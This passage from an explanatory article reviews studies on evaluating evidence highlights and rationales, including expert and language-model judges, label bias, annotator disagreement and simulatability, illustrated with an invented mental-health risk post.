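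One legal expert, Expert A, marked evidence in ten cases, knowing which article the Court had found to be violated. Expert B then received only the highlights from Expert A, MaRC and ISR. For each set, Expert B judged whether the passages together supported the finding of a violation, and whether they were sufficient to infer it or more information was needed.

The table compares Expert B's verdicts with normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two automatic measures of how much the highlights influenced the classifier's output. Higher scores are better on both measures.

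| Highlights | Sufficiency for the classifier | Comprehensiveness for the classifier | Cases that failed both of Expert B's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .25 | .45 | – |
| ISR | .28 | .62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | .61 | .78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC was clearly best on the automatic tests, but most of its highlights did not convince Expert B. Many of the programs' highlights were broken snippets, such as dates, paragraph numbers or clauses without a verb. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which Namazov and colleagues describe as far more sufficient. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because MaRC highlighted more text in total (5,183 tokens) than Expert A (3,959).

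However, the verdicts don't distinguish between a program selecting the wrong part of the text and selecting the right part but cutting the passage badly. Expanding each snippet to a full sentence before showing it to Expert B would have helped to separate these faults. All ten cases were also violations, so the study can't show whether Expert B would have found similar highlights just as convincing, or unconvincing, for the opposite outcome.

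In an earlier round, the experts judged each highlight separately and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues dropped this measure because a single passage conveys very little, while several together can be informative. In the invented post, for example, neither the belief nor the sister's calls would justify "moderate" alone.

The study also shows how wrong labels can enter the data. In one earlier dataset of the Court's cases, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations really were. Most of the others were applications the Court had rejected without deciding whether there was a violation. A system told to justify "no violation" in those cases would have to find evidence for a decision the Court never made.

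### Language models as judges

Expert B's work was expensive, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace it. Three models answered the same two questions about the same 30 sets of highlights, either without examples or with four of Expert B's assessments in the prompt. The table shows their agreement with Expert B in Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

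| Judge | Sufficient: no examples | Sufficient: with examples | Supportive: no examples | Supportive: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .40 | .30 | .29 | .12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | .22 | .20 | .03 | .13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −.03 | .20 | −.23 | .15 |

Even the best figure, .40, has a 95% confidence interval from .05 to .71, and most of the other intervals include zero. Using several judges would not necessarily help. When the examples contained a polished version of Expert B's comments, Gemma's and Mixtral's sufficiency scores agreed with each other at .87, but with Expert B's at only .21 and .19. The two models' scores seem to have reflected a shared standard that differed from the expert's. These models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better. High agreement between models would still be poor evidence that they are right.

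A judge model that is shown the label may also adapt its reasons to fit it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied this with five small open models that compared two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, but one was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarisation program. A fair judge should ignore these labels and declare a tie.

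Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It could not change the notes afterwards and had to base its scores and verdict on them.

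| Procedure | Ties declared when there were no labels | Verdicts changed after swapped labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | about 0% | 76–85% |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Fixed evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% |

Recording the evidence first made the verdicts much more stable. Some of this stability may come from the ties, since a judge that declares a tie has no preference to reverse. But without labels, the judges that used criteria also declared many ties and still changed most of their verdicts.

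The criteria could even make the explanations worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 48–70% of explanations from the criteria-based judges cited the added length as a merit, compared with 30–55% for direct verdicts and 15–26% with fixed evidence. They give no confidence intervals. They also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, but their distances of .75 to .81 look too high to interpret, since unrelated texts should score about .5 on that scale.

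For risk labels, a judge could also quote the relevant passages before it sees the proposed label, then assess how well they fit low, moderate and high risk. This order is meant to keep the judge from omitting a sentence it would otherwise have quoted, such as "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps", because the proposed label is "high".

### Annotators who mark different passages

Experts also disagree about which words support a label. Muscato and colleagues studied two hate speech datasets in which several people had labelled each text and marked the words that justified their label. The average overlap between annotators' marked words was .35 for the English posts and .67 for the Portuguese comments. The usual solution is to keep only the words that most annotators marked.

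Suppose three clinicians mark the invented post as follows:

| Passage | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 | Majority | Graded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not slept properly for weeks" | – | Marked | – | No | .33 |
| "Nobody would notice if I were gone" | Marked | Marked | Marked | Yes | 1 |
| "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps" | – | – | Marked | No | .33 |

The majority version keeps only the sentence that would suit any risk level. The sister's calls count the same as a passage nobody marked, so a system loses precision if it highlights them. Graded values keep the minority's evidence and show how many people chose it.

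Majority highlights can also leave out evidence for a competing label. In an English example from Muscato and colleagues, two annotators chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive". Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the word "idiot", which is a sensible reason to call a post offensive rather than hateful. The majority version omits that word, so readers lose a clue to why the annotators disagreed.

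Training on graded marks did not always help. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to direct their attention towards the marked words. On the English posts, where annotators disagreed more, the best graded version raised word-level F1 from .651 to .681, but another lowered it to .474. On the Portuguese comments, the version that did best in English scored .655, compared with .745 for training on the majority's marks. These results come from a single random seed, but they suggest that graded marks are more useful when annotators really disagree.

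People also disagree about whether finished highlights are good. Five annotators rated the highlights for 40 English posts from 1 to 5, and their agreement was low. In one case, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4. An average expert rating can hide as much disagreement as a majority highlight does, so reporting the individual ratings would be better. The annotators also had to rate faithfulness by guessing whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to do this.

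### Predicting the label from the evidence

Simulatability avoids asking people whether they like the evidence. It measures whether an explanation helps a reader to predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this on three language models that answered questions about short passages. A predictor, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to another question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer. Simulatability is the difference:

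Δ = score with the explanation − score without it

The table shows the gain in percentage points of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most important word or short phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Selected evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
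| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Whole sentences helped far more than isolated words, which supports expanding "were gone" to the sentence around it. But adding important words to the sentence reduced the gain for every model. Fluent rewording helped very little.

Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and less from information about how Llama in particular behaves. The predictor was a language model, so the results may not hold for human readers.

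In the 2024 CLPsych task, an expert assigned the label, so a reader would have to predict the expert's choice. A clinician could receive only the evidence and choose between low, moderate and high risk. Given "Nobody would notice if I were gone", the clinician would probably be undecided between moderate and high, and adding the sister's calls might be enough for them to choose. The evidence must not mention the risk level, or an empty summary such as "this post shows a moderate risk" would get a perfect score.

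Even without such leaks, a system can do well by selecting whatever text suits the label it received, so the test also needs swapped labels. Suppose the system receives "high" for the invented post, whose correct label is "moderate". If the clinician then predicts "high" from the highlights, the prediction matches the supplied label, but the clinician has missed the mistake. Good evidence would lead the clinician to predict "moderate", or at least to doubt "high".
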